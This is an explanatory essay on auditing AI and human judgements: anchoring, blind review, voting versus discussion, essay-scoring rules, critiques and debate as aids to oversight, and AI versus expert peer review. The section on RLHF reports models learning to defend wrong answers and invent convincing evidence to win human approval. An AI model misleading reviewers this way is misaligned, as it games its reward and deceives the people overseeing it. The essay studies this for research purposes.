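Reviewers should also record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise they are prone to *anchoring*, relying too heavily on the first answer they see. The pairs in the NHS study looked at the scans first, but then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks before giving their only decision, so nobody can tell how many would have decided differently without the notes and marks. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without the AI's result, which they saw only if the case went to a consensus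 meeting. This protects the first two readings from anchoring, but not the meeting's decision. If reviewers record an answer before and after seeing the others' answers, an auditor can count how often they switched, and in which direction.

In a *blind review*, the reviewer doesn't know which judgement came from the model. The simplest method is to label the two judgements A and B at random for each case and show them in the same format. Confidence scores, writing style or unusually neat bounding boxes can still reveal which judgement is the model's. An auditor can check for this by asking reviewers to guess the source. If they guess correctly in 70 of 100 cases, when chance would give about 50, the blinding has failed.

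Blinding doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary evidence. For a scan, that evidence might be a biopsy or a later scan. For an online comment, it might be the rest of the conversation.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labelled how well supported each of 800 reviewers' claims about scientific papers was. Two language models labelled every claim, and a person settled their disagreements. The whole process ran twice, once with the discussion between the reviewers and the papers' authors as evidence, and once with the papers themselves. The two sets of labels matched on only 175 claims (22%), compared with about 20% expected by chance.

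Yet the labels based on the discussions matched those of two human annotators on 90.3% of 300 claims, so high agreement with people didn't show that the labels would stay the same if the evidence changed. Judging a claim from the discussion is a somewhat different task from judging it from the paper alone, since an author may concede a point in discussion that the paper can't settle. A project has to decide which of the two it wants to measure before it chooses what reviewers will see.

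### When reviewers know that the first reader was AI

Warren and colleagues considered blinding impossible because the AI's marks appear on the scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) made blinding possible by displaying everyone's marks as the same kind of box. They used scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each scan first, and four other radiologists then reviewed it with the marks visible. The researchers randomly chose who read first and whether the reviewer was told who it was.

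Reviewers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether the first reading came from the AI or a human, and in 13.6% when they didn't. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI, mainly because reviewers rejected its false alarms. Even so, final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI had raised many more false alarms.

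The reviewers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had correctly marked. They knew the mark came from the AI in seven of the 13 cases, and didn't know in six, so knowing probably wasn't the main reason. Most of the 13 were small or subtle, and the AI's false alarms may have distracted the reviewers. More than a third of the women had cancer, which probably made reviewers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening, so correction rates may be lower there. The comparison between informed and uninformed reviewers is still fair because they were randomly assigned.

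This result seems to count against blind review, since reviewers did better when they knew the source. They had been told how accurate the AI was and what mistakes it tended to make, which is useful when deciding whether to recall a patient. But if reviewers in an audit reject doubtful alarms because they believe the AI raises too many, the audit will seem to confirm that belief, whether or not it is true. To get both a fair measurement and a good decision, a hospital could ask for a blind ruling first, then reveal the source and let the reviewer change the ruling. The audit would use the first ruling and the patient's doctors would use the second.

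### Judging from scratch and editing a model's answer

Showing people the model's answer before they judge saves time, but it usually makes them agree with the model more. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared judging with and without the model's answer in TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems. Judges decided whether the passage cited for an AI-written sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all. They judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's answer, and another 4,165 after seeing it.

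The researchers then sampled 537 of the disagreements and had an independent person judge them from scratch.

| | Judging from scratch | Editing GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| In disagreements, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| In disagreements, the independent person agreed with the first judge | 31% | 37% |

The bottom two rows don't add up to 100% because there were three possible answers. If the independent person was right, the first judges were wrong more often than GPT-4o in the cases they disputed. The judges who edited had seen GPT-4o's answer and chose to replace it. Their replacements were right 37% of the time, compared with 52% for the answers they replaced.

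But the independent person may have been more lenient. In these disputed cases, they chose "full support" half the time, while the first judges chose "no support" 47% of the time. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the first judges, so a lenient reviewer would have agreed with it more often. A second language model agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but that is weak evidence because models often make the same mistakes.

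The mistakes Thakur and colleagues describe suggest that the disagreements come from more than differences in strictness. Some human judges overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing, or choosing "partial support" because a passage was on the right theme.

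### Why more agreement doesn't mean more accuracy

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% doesn't show that editing improved the labels. The two groups of judges worked on different topics, so some of the rise may come from easier cases. And people who copy a model will agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. After seeing the model's answer, they adopt it in a random half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

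| Model's accuracy | Agreement before | Agreement after | Person's accuracy before | Person's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 88.5% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 56% | 78% | 80% | 70% |

Agreement rises in every row, and it rises most with the worst model because the person has more disagreements to concede. The person becomes more accurate only if the model was already more accurate than they were, which is what the audit is meant to test.

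People may not copy the model's answers at random. Even a mediocre model's answer might make them more accurate by prompting them to reread a sentence they had skimmed. To test this, a researcher could randomly assign the same cases to both ways of working, then have someone who has seen neither set of answers judge a sample that includes cases where the editors accepted the model's answer. Thakur and colleagues had only disagreements rechecked, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the editors copied.

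### One expert, a vote or a panel

A project with several reviewers can rely on one of them, take a majority vote, or have them discuss each case until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared these methods on 1,813 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded each photograph for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached agreement. They agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs but did not join the discussions.

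| Share of the 210 detected | Each person alone | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74–82% | 88.1% |
| General ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 83.8% |

A single specialist was a poor standard. If a model had detected all 210 cases, scoring it against the specialist who found the fewest would have counted about 54 of its correct detections as false alarms.

Voting helped because the three ophthalmologists missed different cases. If they had missed cases independently, their majority vote would have found about 85% of them, close to the actual 83.8%. Discussion then added 25 cases and removed 10, which corrected errors in the vote if the agreed grades were right.

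The reasons for the changes make that fairly plausible. A specialist checked why the ophthalmologists' vote had differed from the agreed grades. Most often, they had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The next most common reason was that they had confused disease and artefacts, such as spots caused by dust on the lens. Once someone points out such a mistake, the others can look again and check.

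Discussion can also uncover a flaw in the grading rules that a vote would hide. When grading a related condition, some specialists counted fatty deposits in a wider area around the centre of the retina than others did. A vote would have adopted whichever reading two specialists shared on each photograph. In discussion, the specialists noticed the difference, agreed on one definition, and regraded every photograph it might affect. They also found that the standard definitions left some borderline grades unclear, and agreed on more precise ones.

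But the study can't prove that discussion is more accurate than voting, because it used the result of the discussion as the correct answer. The vote could match that standard but never beat it. The specialists didn't discuss photographs they had all agreed on, so any disease they all missed went undetected. A confident member can also talk the others out of a correct answer, and agreement reached that way is no better evidence than agreement reached by copying a model. Recording everyone's first grade, as Krause and colleagues did, at least shows who changed their mind.

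Discussion also takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to use votes to catch careless mistakes and save discussion for cases where the vote is split or the graders seem to be applying different rules.

### Medical experts and fact-checkers

More expertise doesn't guarantee a stable answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They selected 834 passages, and annotators had disagreed with one another or with OpenAI's GPT-5 on almost all of them. Medical experts ruled on each passage using their professional judgement, and fact-checkers ruled on it by looking for published evidence.

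Experts and fact-checkers gave the same ruling 73% of the time. In 18% of cases only the expert found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checker did. Experts may notice advice that is clinically unwise but contradicts no source, while fact-checkers can find a source that an expert doesn't know or remember. In 12% of their first judgements, the experts said they needed to do more research.

Differences in method explain only part of the disagreement, because reviewers using the same method also disagreed. Two experts agreed on 81% of the 114 passages they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203. The experts' 81% is close to what chance would produce, since they found an error 89% of the time and two people who did that at random would agree on 80% of passages. Nearly every passage had already drawn an objection, so "error" was usually a safe answer.

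The choice of reviewer also changed how good GPT-5 looked. It had found 71% of the errors when judged by the experts' rulings and 80% when judged by the fact-checkers' rulings. About 90% of its objections were correct in both cases. Cecil and Freedman suggest that GPT-5 works more like someone checking published sources than like a clinician.

Anchoring may have inflated these scores. Both kinds of reviewer judged the passage first, then read the comments of the annotators and GPT-5 before giving a final ruling. Some experts who had found no error changed their minds after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but wrong comment could have misled them. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again and scored its new objections against the same rulings, it scored lower. Its original comments may have swayed the reviewers, but the score could also have dropped because nobody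 had ruled on some of the errors it found the second time.

One expert's ruling is a weak standard for a disputed medical claim. It would be better for an expert and a fact-checker to each rule before seeing any comments, then discuss any cases where they differ, using the published evidence. If they still disagree, the auditor should record the case as unsettled.

### Calling another reader when scores differ

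Large exams can't send every essay to a panel, so some use a fixed gap between two scores to decide when to call another reader. On the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate schools, a person and software called e-rater each scored an essay from 0 to 6. If the scores were close, the person's score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. According to PowerScore, a test-preparation company, the exam adopted this rule in 2008 and called a second reader when the gap was half a point or more. ETS, which runs the GRE, explains that the second reader was there to check whether, for example, the first had been tired or something in the essay had misled the software.

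The rule is good at catching slips. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, but a tired reader gives it a 3 and the software gives it 4.1. A second reader gives it a 4, so the final score is the average, 3.5. This halves the error but doesn't remove it, because the tired reader's score still counts.

Like any review limited to disagreements, the rule misses shared mistakes, such as the person and the software both overrating a long essay. Scores can also match by coincidence. Barkaoui and Woodworth point out that people and software may give similar marks for different reasons, and cite evidence that e-rater gives too much weight to organisation and sometimes too little to content. For example, the software might take a point off an essay for its content, while a tired reader might take one off without good reason.

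Under this rule, the software's score can also never override the human scores. If the software is right but both readers share a bias, their scores replace the correct one. The NHS reviews have the same problem, because the model can trigger another review but people with the same biases make the decision.

ETS later let the software's score count. Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores, and PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes a rule that averages the two if they "closely agree" and otherwise uses the average of two people's scores. Averaging gives the software some influence when it is right, but it also lets small biases affect the final score. If the software consistently marks one group of students 0.4 points too low and the rule accepts differences of up to half a point, those students lose 0.2 points each and no one checks.

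*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that e-rater and human readers gave noticeably different average scores to some demographic groups. Under the older rule, the gap check kept these differences from harming students' results. When researchers deliberately biased the software in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014), the need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, yet agreement between the overall writing scores went up.

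A random sample can reveal problems that don't cause the model and its annotators to disagree. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a school exam system in which software sends the essays it is least sure about to people, and the agency also checks the software's performance on a random sample of all essays. For that sample to reveal a bias shared by the software and the people scoring it, those people need more than the usual training and instructions. For instance, if long essays are getting too much credit, they could score shortened versions that make the same argument.

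## How can people review a judgement they could not have made themselves?

People can sometimes check a judgement they could not have made, as long as the model points to evidence they can verify, such as a line in a document or an input that makes a program fail. Written critiques and debates between models can help reviewers find that evidence. Without it, reviewers can only go by how convincing an answer sounds, so their approval is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

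When a model judges better than every available reviewer, a reviewer may overrule it when it is right, as the NHS reviewers did when they rejected recalls for cancers they couldn't see. A reviewer may also uphold a wrong answer because the model's explanation is persuasive. The reviewer is unlikely to notice either mistake at the time, and a second reviewer of the same ability may well repeat it.

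### When checking is easier than judging

Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pen can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, an expert may need an hour to find a bug in a program, but a beginner can confirm it by running the program on an input that makes it fail.

Only some judgements come with evidence like this. A model's objection is easier to check than its approval. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none takes more than a single input. A reviewer can confirm that a summary contradicts an article by reading the two conflicting sentences, but has to read the whole article to confirm that nothing in it conflicts.

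Some evidence also takes expertise to interpret. A box on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't help if the radiologist sees nothing unusual there. A model that rates one essay as better argued than another can quote the passages that led to its rating, but a reviewer still has to judge how much those passages matter.

### Written critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's comments help people find mistakes (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

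CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, and longer critiques listed more real problems and more imaginary ones.

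When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. This fits the idea that checking a reported bug is easier than finding one.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

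The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% comes from a separate check of answers chosen without the critic. If the critic had objected to half of the answers, for example, its critiques would have led people to mark down 12% of all answers. Some people may also have lowered a rating because they believed a false critique. To measure this, researchers could mix in critiques of invented problems and count how often people believe them.

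The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to. They also warn that critics could remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent new ones.

### Critics that are weaker than the model

A person reviewing a model with better judgement than their own has a harder task than CriticGPT, which came from the same model family as the model it criticised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can still make useful comments. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model can suggest, for instance, that the strong model has overlooked a condition, without having to know the right answer or give a verdict.

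The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. In the last two columns, a question counts as correct if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | Strong model, one attempt | With weak critic, one attempt | Strong model, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
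| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the weak model was right only 40% of the time by itself, yet the strong model did slightly better with the weak model's comments. The improvement was only two of the 60 problems, both on one attempt and over 16. On the other two tests, the gains are larger over 16 attempts than on one, but a user benefits from them only if someone can recognise which of the 16 answers is right.

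Some of the improvement may also come simply from having a chance to revise, regardless of what the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues tried giving the strong model critiques that had previously led it to change a right answer to a wrong one, where they could find any. Over 16 attempts, it still scored 88.0% at following instructions, compared with 77.8% without revising. On the science questions, such critiques lowered its score to 83.3%, slightly below its score without a critic, so misleading comments can cancel the benefit.

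Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the helpful critiques so that it could later work without a critic. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which they could check because these questions have known answers. This filter doesn't work for judgements that no one can verify. The simpler procedure, in which a person comments and the model revises, needs no answer key, but someone must still decide whether the revised answer is better than the original.

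### Debate between two models

A reviewer who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Models that could read the stories advised judges who could not.

In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. They wrote their arguments at the same time, in three rounds, and could respond to each other from the second round. They could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The judge then chose an answer. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

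| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who had read the stories were right at least 89% of the time, and the human judges in debates did almost as well. A judge who always believed the single adviser would have been right half the time, so the people with one adviser must have rejected many of the false arguments.

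Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. In tests, model judges became more accurate when they judged a debate but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. In a debate, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer had no opponent to point out the weak points in its argument.

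The judges in the experiment could understand the story but had no access to it, so a verified quotation could give them what they were missing. A reviewer of a superhuman model may be unable to follow the reasoning, and then a quotation may not help. The researchers also chose questions with one clearly correct answer and always assigned it to one of the debaters. If both answers are wrong, or both debaters overlook the same fact, the judge may never find out.

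### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

Developers often train models on human approval, usually through a reward model, and this can reward answers that merely look right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and reviewers accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 64 answers (48 right and 16 wrong), so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers accept 65% of them. They accept 74 answers (48 right and 26 wrong), and the model seems to have improved. But it still gets 60 questions right, and the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen to about 65%.

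Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Their experiment compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

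| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read, but often passed every test the students wrote.

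The three-minute time limit may explain part of the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in that time. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and people with more time might have caught more of the mistakes.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they describe as major bugs in the experiment's code, which made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. When they fixed and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can encourage misleading answers. The original results still suggest that people find some wrong answers much harder to spot than others, but they are weak evidence that normal training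 produces such answers. Khan and colleagues' results with a single adviser support the general worry, although their study deliberately selected for persuasive arguments.

### Models as reviewers

Another model might be able to review a judgement that people can't, but model reviewers can be biased too. Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026) describes Google's guidance on models that grade other models' work. These graders may prefer longer answers, change their verdict when the order of two answers is reversed, give too much credit for grammar and formatting, and favour answers from related models. They can also miss wrong or unsafe answers.

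Google recommends three checks. The first is to give the judge the same answer several times and see whether its score changes. The second is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but it detects no errors and its kappa is 0. The third is to give separate judges one criterion each, such as accuracy or tone, and to compare at least two different models' scores for the same answer.

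These checks can expose a bad judge, but they can't confirm that a judge is better than people. A judge can make the same mistake every time. If it outperforms the human experts, the second check counts its correct disagreements against it. Two models can also agree because they share a mistake, as Mao's astronomy pilot and Kohli's nine judges showed.

Adding more models as reviewers doesn't help much when they have the same blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a set of answers. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss fewer than 1% of them. But if half of the errors each reviewer misses are ones that none of them can detect, all three will miss about 10%. Adding ten more reviewers with the same blind spots would still leave that 10% undetected.

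Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that models tend to raise the same points when they review scientific papers. They compared criticisms by three models with those by the official human reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two models overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two people. Two reviewers may raise the same point because it is important, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share mistakes. The researchers also limited the models to five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to pick the same main problems. Still, a journal that replaced three human reviewers with three models would probably get a narrower range of opinions.

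### AI and expert reviews of research papers

Academic peer review is a good test of these problems because few people know enough to judge whether an expert's criticism of a new paper is correct. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give researchers detailed feedback before they submit to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the feedback they received as high or very high.

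Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions: with the experts' instructions and no tools, and with a purpose-written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company to avoid bias towards a related model. They had it compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same review both times.

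Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI. This is better than only hiding which review was the AI's, because the editors had no reason to look for clues.

EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 132 pairs where its choice didn't depend on the order of the reviews, and that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 comparisons.

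Length and style don't seem to explain the result. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that the AI won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI's style without changing their arguments, and the human reviews still didn't win any comparisons.

The same article reports that the editors agreed 87% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 80% of the time with one another. The higher figure is probably not separate support for the AI judge. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair the editors saw, the 87% is just how often the editors chose the AI review (26 out of 30 times). Editors who each picked the AI review at random 87% of the time would agree with one another on about 77% of pairs, close to the reported 80%. The editors clearly preferred the AI reviews overall,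 but these agreement rates give little evidence that they could tell when a particular human review was better.

### Does a preferred review contain correct criticisms?

The editors hadn't read the papers, so they could judge whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but not whether the authors had really made the mistakes it described. GPT-5.5 also made its main comparison from the reviews alone. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when the researchers later gave it the full papers, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This answers the objection that GPT-5.5 hadn't seen the papers, but its preference still doesn't prove that the criticisms were correct.

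Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections to the comparison. A language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria people had written independently. The editors also apparently weren't experts in the papers' subjects. If one model generates the criteria, another writes the review and a third compares the results, all three may reflect the same standard for a good review.

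King and Worthington tested correctness separately. They had a model split the reviews into claims about the paper and check each one against the manuscript. It found errors in 152 of 956 checks of the experts' claims (15.9%) and in 57 of 1,039 checks of the AI's claims (5.5%), according to EconoTimes. This is much better evidence than a preference, because people can use the paper to show that a claim is false. For example, if a reviewer complains that the authors never tested an alternative explanation, anyone can find the section where they did.

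The researchers also tested the model that did the checking. 新智元 reports that people rechecked 90 of its rulings and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked a claim by Claude as false. The researchers also planted 258 claims, each made false by changing a few words, and the model caught every one. As with other planted cases, though, real misreadings may be subtler than these.

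This audit leaves out many of the criticisms that matter most, because it counted a claim as wrong only if something in the manuscript contradicted it. A reviewer who wrongly says that a statistical method is unsuitable for the data may contradict nothing in the paper, and a reviewer who makes only vague suggestions may have no errors. The audit also covered the AI reviews written without tools, while the 132 wins went to those written with web search. The researchers checked 651 works cited in the reviews written with web search and found that all of them existed.

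Kim and colleagues tested the criticisms more directly. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in the scientists' own fields. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those top-rated people, but scored well because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

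The two studies reached different conclusions about errors. King and Worthington used a newer model and papers mainly from the social sciences, and compared the model with all the experts instead of the best one for each paper. The definition of an error may matter as much as these differences. Kim and colleagues found that many of the AI's incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a field's usual methods. A specialist can recognise these mistakes, but checking the criticisms against the manuscript may not reveal them. Other incorrect criticisms came from the AI losing track of material in long papers or exaggerating minor problems.

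*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than another individual reviewer did, but most of this advantage disappeared after accounting for length. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mainly from raising more points. The finding doesn't contradict King and Worthington's results for reviews of similar length, because they measured which review a judge preferred, not how many human concerns it covered.

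King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors one kind of review and having specialists compare the revised papers without knowing which kind each author received. They could also plant serious flaws in finished papers and count how many each reviewer finds. Turner points out that the study also doesn't cover peer review's other purpose, helping editors decide what to publish. Turner thinks an accountable person should make that decision, because it depends on what a field ought to read as well as on whether a paper is sound.

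## What should change after a review: the label, the rules or the model?

The right change depends on what caused the disagreement. Developers should correct the model after a model error and the label after an annotator's slip. If the rule is at fault, they should rewrite it and have annotators relabel every case it affects. In a genuine dispute, they should record how opinion was divided. A developer who mistakes an annotator's slip for a model error will train the model to repeat the slip. Correcting labels only where they differ from the model's answers will overstate the model's accuracy.

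### A remedy for each cause

| Cause | Remedy | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Train the model on correctly labelled cases of the same kind, or reword its instructions | Test it on new cases of that kind |
| Annotator's slip | Correct the label | Look for similar slips in the annotator's other labels |
| Rule defect | Rewrite the rule and relabel every case it affects, including cases on which everyone agreed | See whether new annotators apply the rule in the same way |
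| Genuine dispute | Record how many people gave each answer, and who they were | Decide separately how to treat such cases |

Reviewers should check the rule first, because changing it can change which answer is right. They should also consider that a disagreement can have two causes at once. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 examples from FOLIO, a dataset that pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic. They found 117 incorrect translations and 49 sentences with more than one defensible translation, and 37 examples had both problems. Correcting only the translation in those 37 would still penalise a model that chose another defensible reading.

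### One comment, four explanations

Suppose a platform bans insults based on where people come from. Someone writes "Typical islander, late again". The model flags the comment, but the annotator labels it "fine".

The model made an error if the rules allow friendly teasing between people from the same place and the thread shows two brothers from the island joking. A developer can test whether the model took the thread into account by showing it the comment with and without the thread.

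The annotator's label is a slip if the rules list "calling islanders lazy or late" as a banned insult, with no exception for teasing. In that case, the annotator would probably flag the comment if shown it again a week later without the old label.

If the rules don't mention teasing, the rules are at fault. Annotators would then disagree with each other, but each would tend to give the same answer if asked twice and could point to a sensible reading of the rules. Most of them would agree once the platform said whether it allows teasing.

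The dispute is genuine if the rules ban teasing that demeans people and everyone has read the thread, but informed people, including islanders, still disagree about whether this comment is demeaning.

Asking 20 more annotators, before and after clarifying the rule, would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Would remove it under the current rule | Would remove it under a clearer rule |
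|---|---|---|
| Model error | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Slip | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Rule defect | 10 of 20 | 2 or 18 of 20, depending on the new rule |
| Genuine dispute | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The first row has another possible explanation. If "islander" is a local slur that none of the annotators recognise, 19 of them could be wrong and the model right. More votes from similar people wouldn't reveal this, but asking islanders might.

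### Finding the cause in a pattern of labels

A single disputed case often fits several explanations, so it helps to compare many cases. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

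Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Correcting these labels one at a time would be slow, and clearer instructions or training would prevent more of the errors. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts had called those replies safe, but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough, so Oesterling and colleagues recommend clarifying the policy.

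The fitted rules are only approximations. Rules of this kind predicted 71% to 83% of the labels assigned by language models. A reviewer should therefore test a suspected cause, for example by changing only the user's message and checking whether the annotator's answer changes.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that also divide people, and took this as a sign that the texts or rules are ambiguous. This is a good reason to check the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is at fault, because both annotators and models also make more mistakes on difficult texts.

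The way a project asks its question can also create disagreement. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 33 students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers, once by rating each answer and once by choosing the better one. The same two students judged each pair both times. The sets of pairs that strongly divided the students in each format overlapped by only about a quarter. With two people per pair, some of this change must be random error, but asking the question another way is still worthwhile before recording a genuine dispute.

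### Lawyers who disagreed about documents

In American lawsuits, one side can require the other to hand over all its documents on a topic. Lawyers who review the same documents often disagree about which ones qualify, and some have concluded there is no correct answer. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), Grossman and Cormack tested whether such disagreements come from arguable cases or human error. They expected mostly arguable cases.

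Inconsistency proves little by itself. In one experiment, eleven legal experts judged by eye which of 25 T shapes were taller than they were wide. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case.

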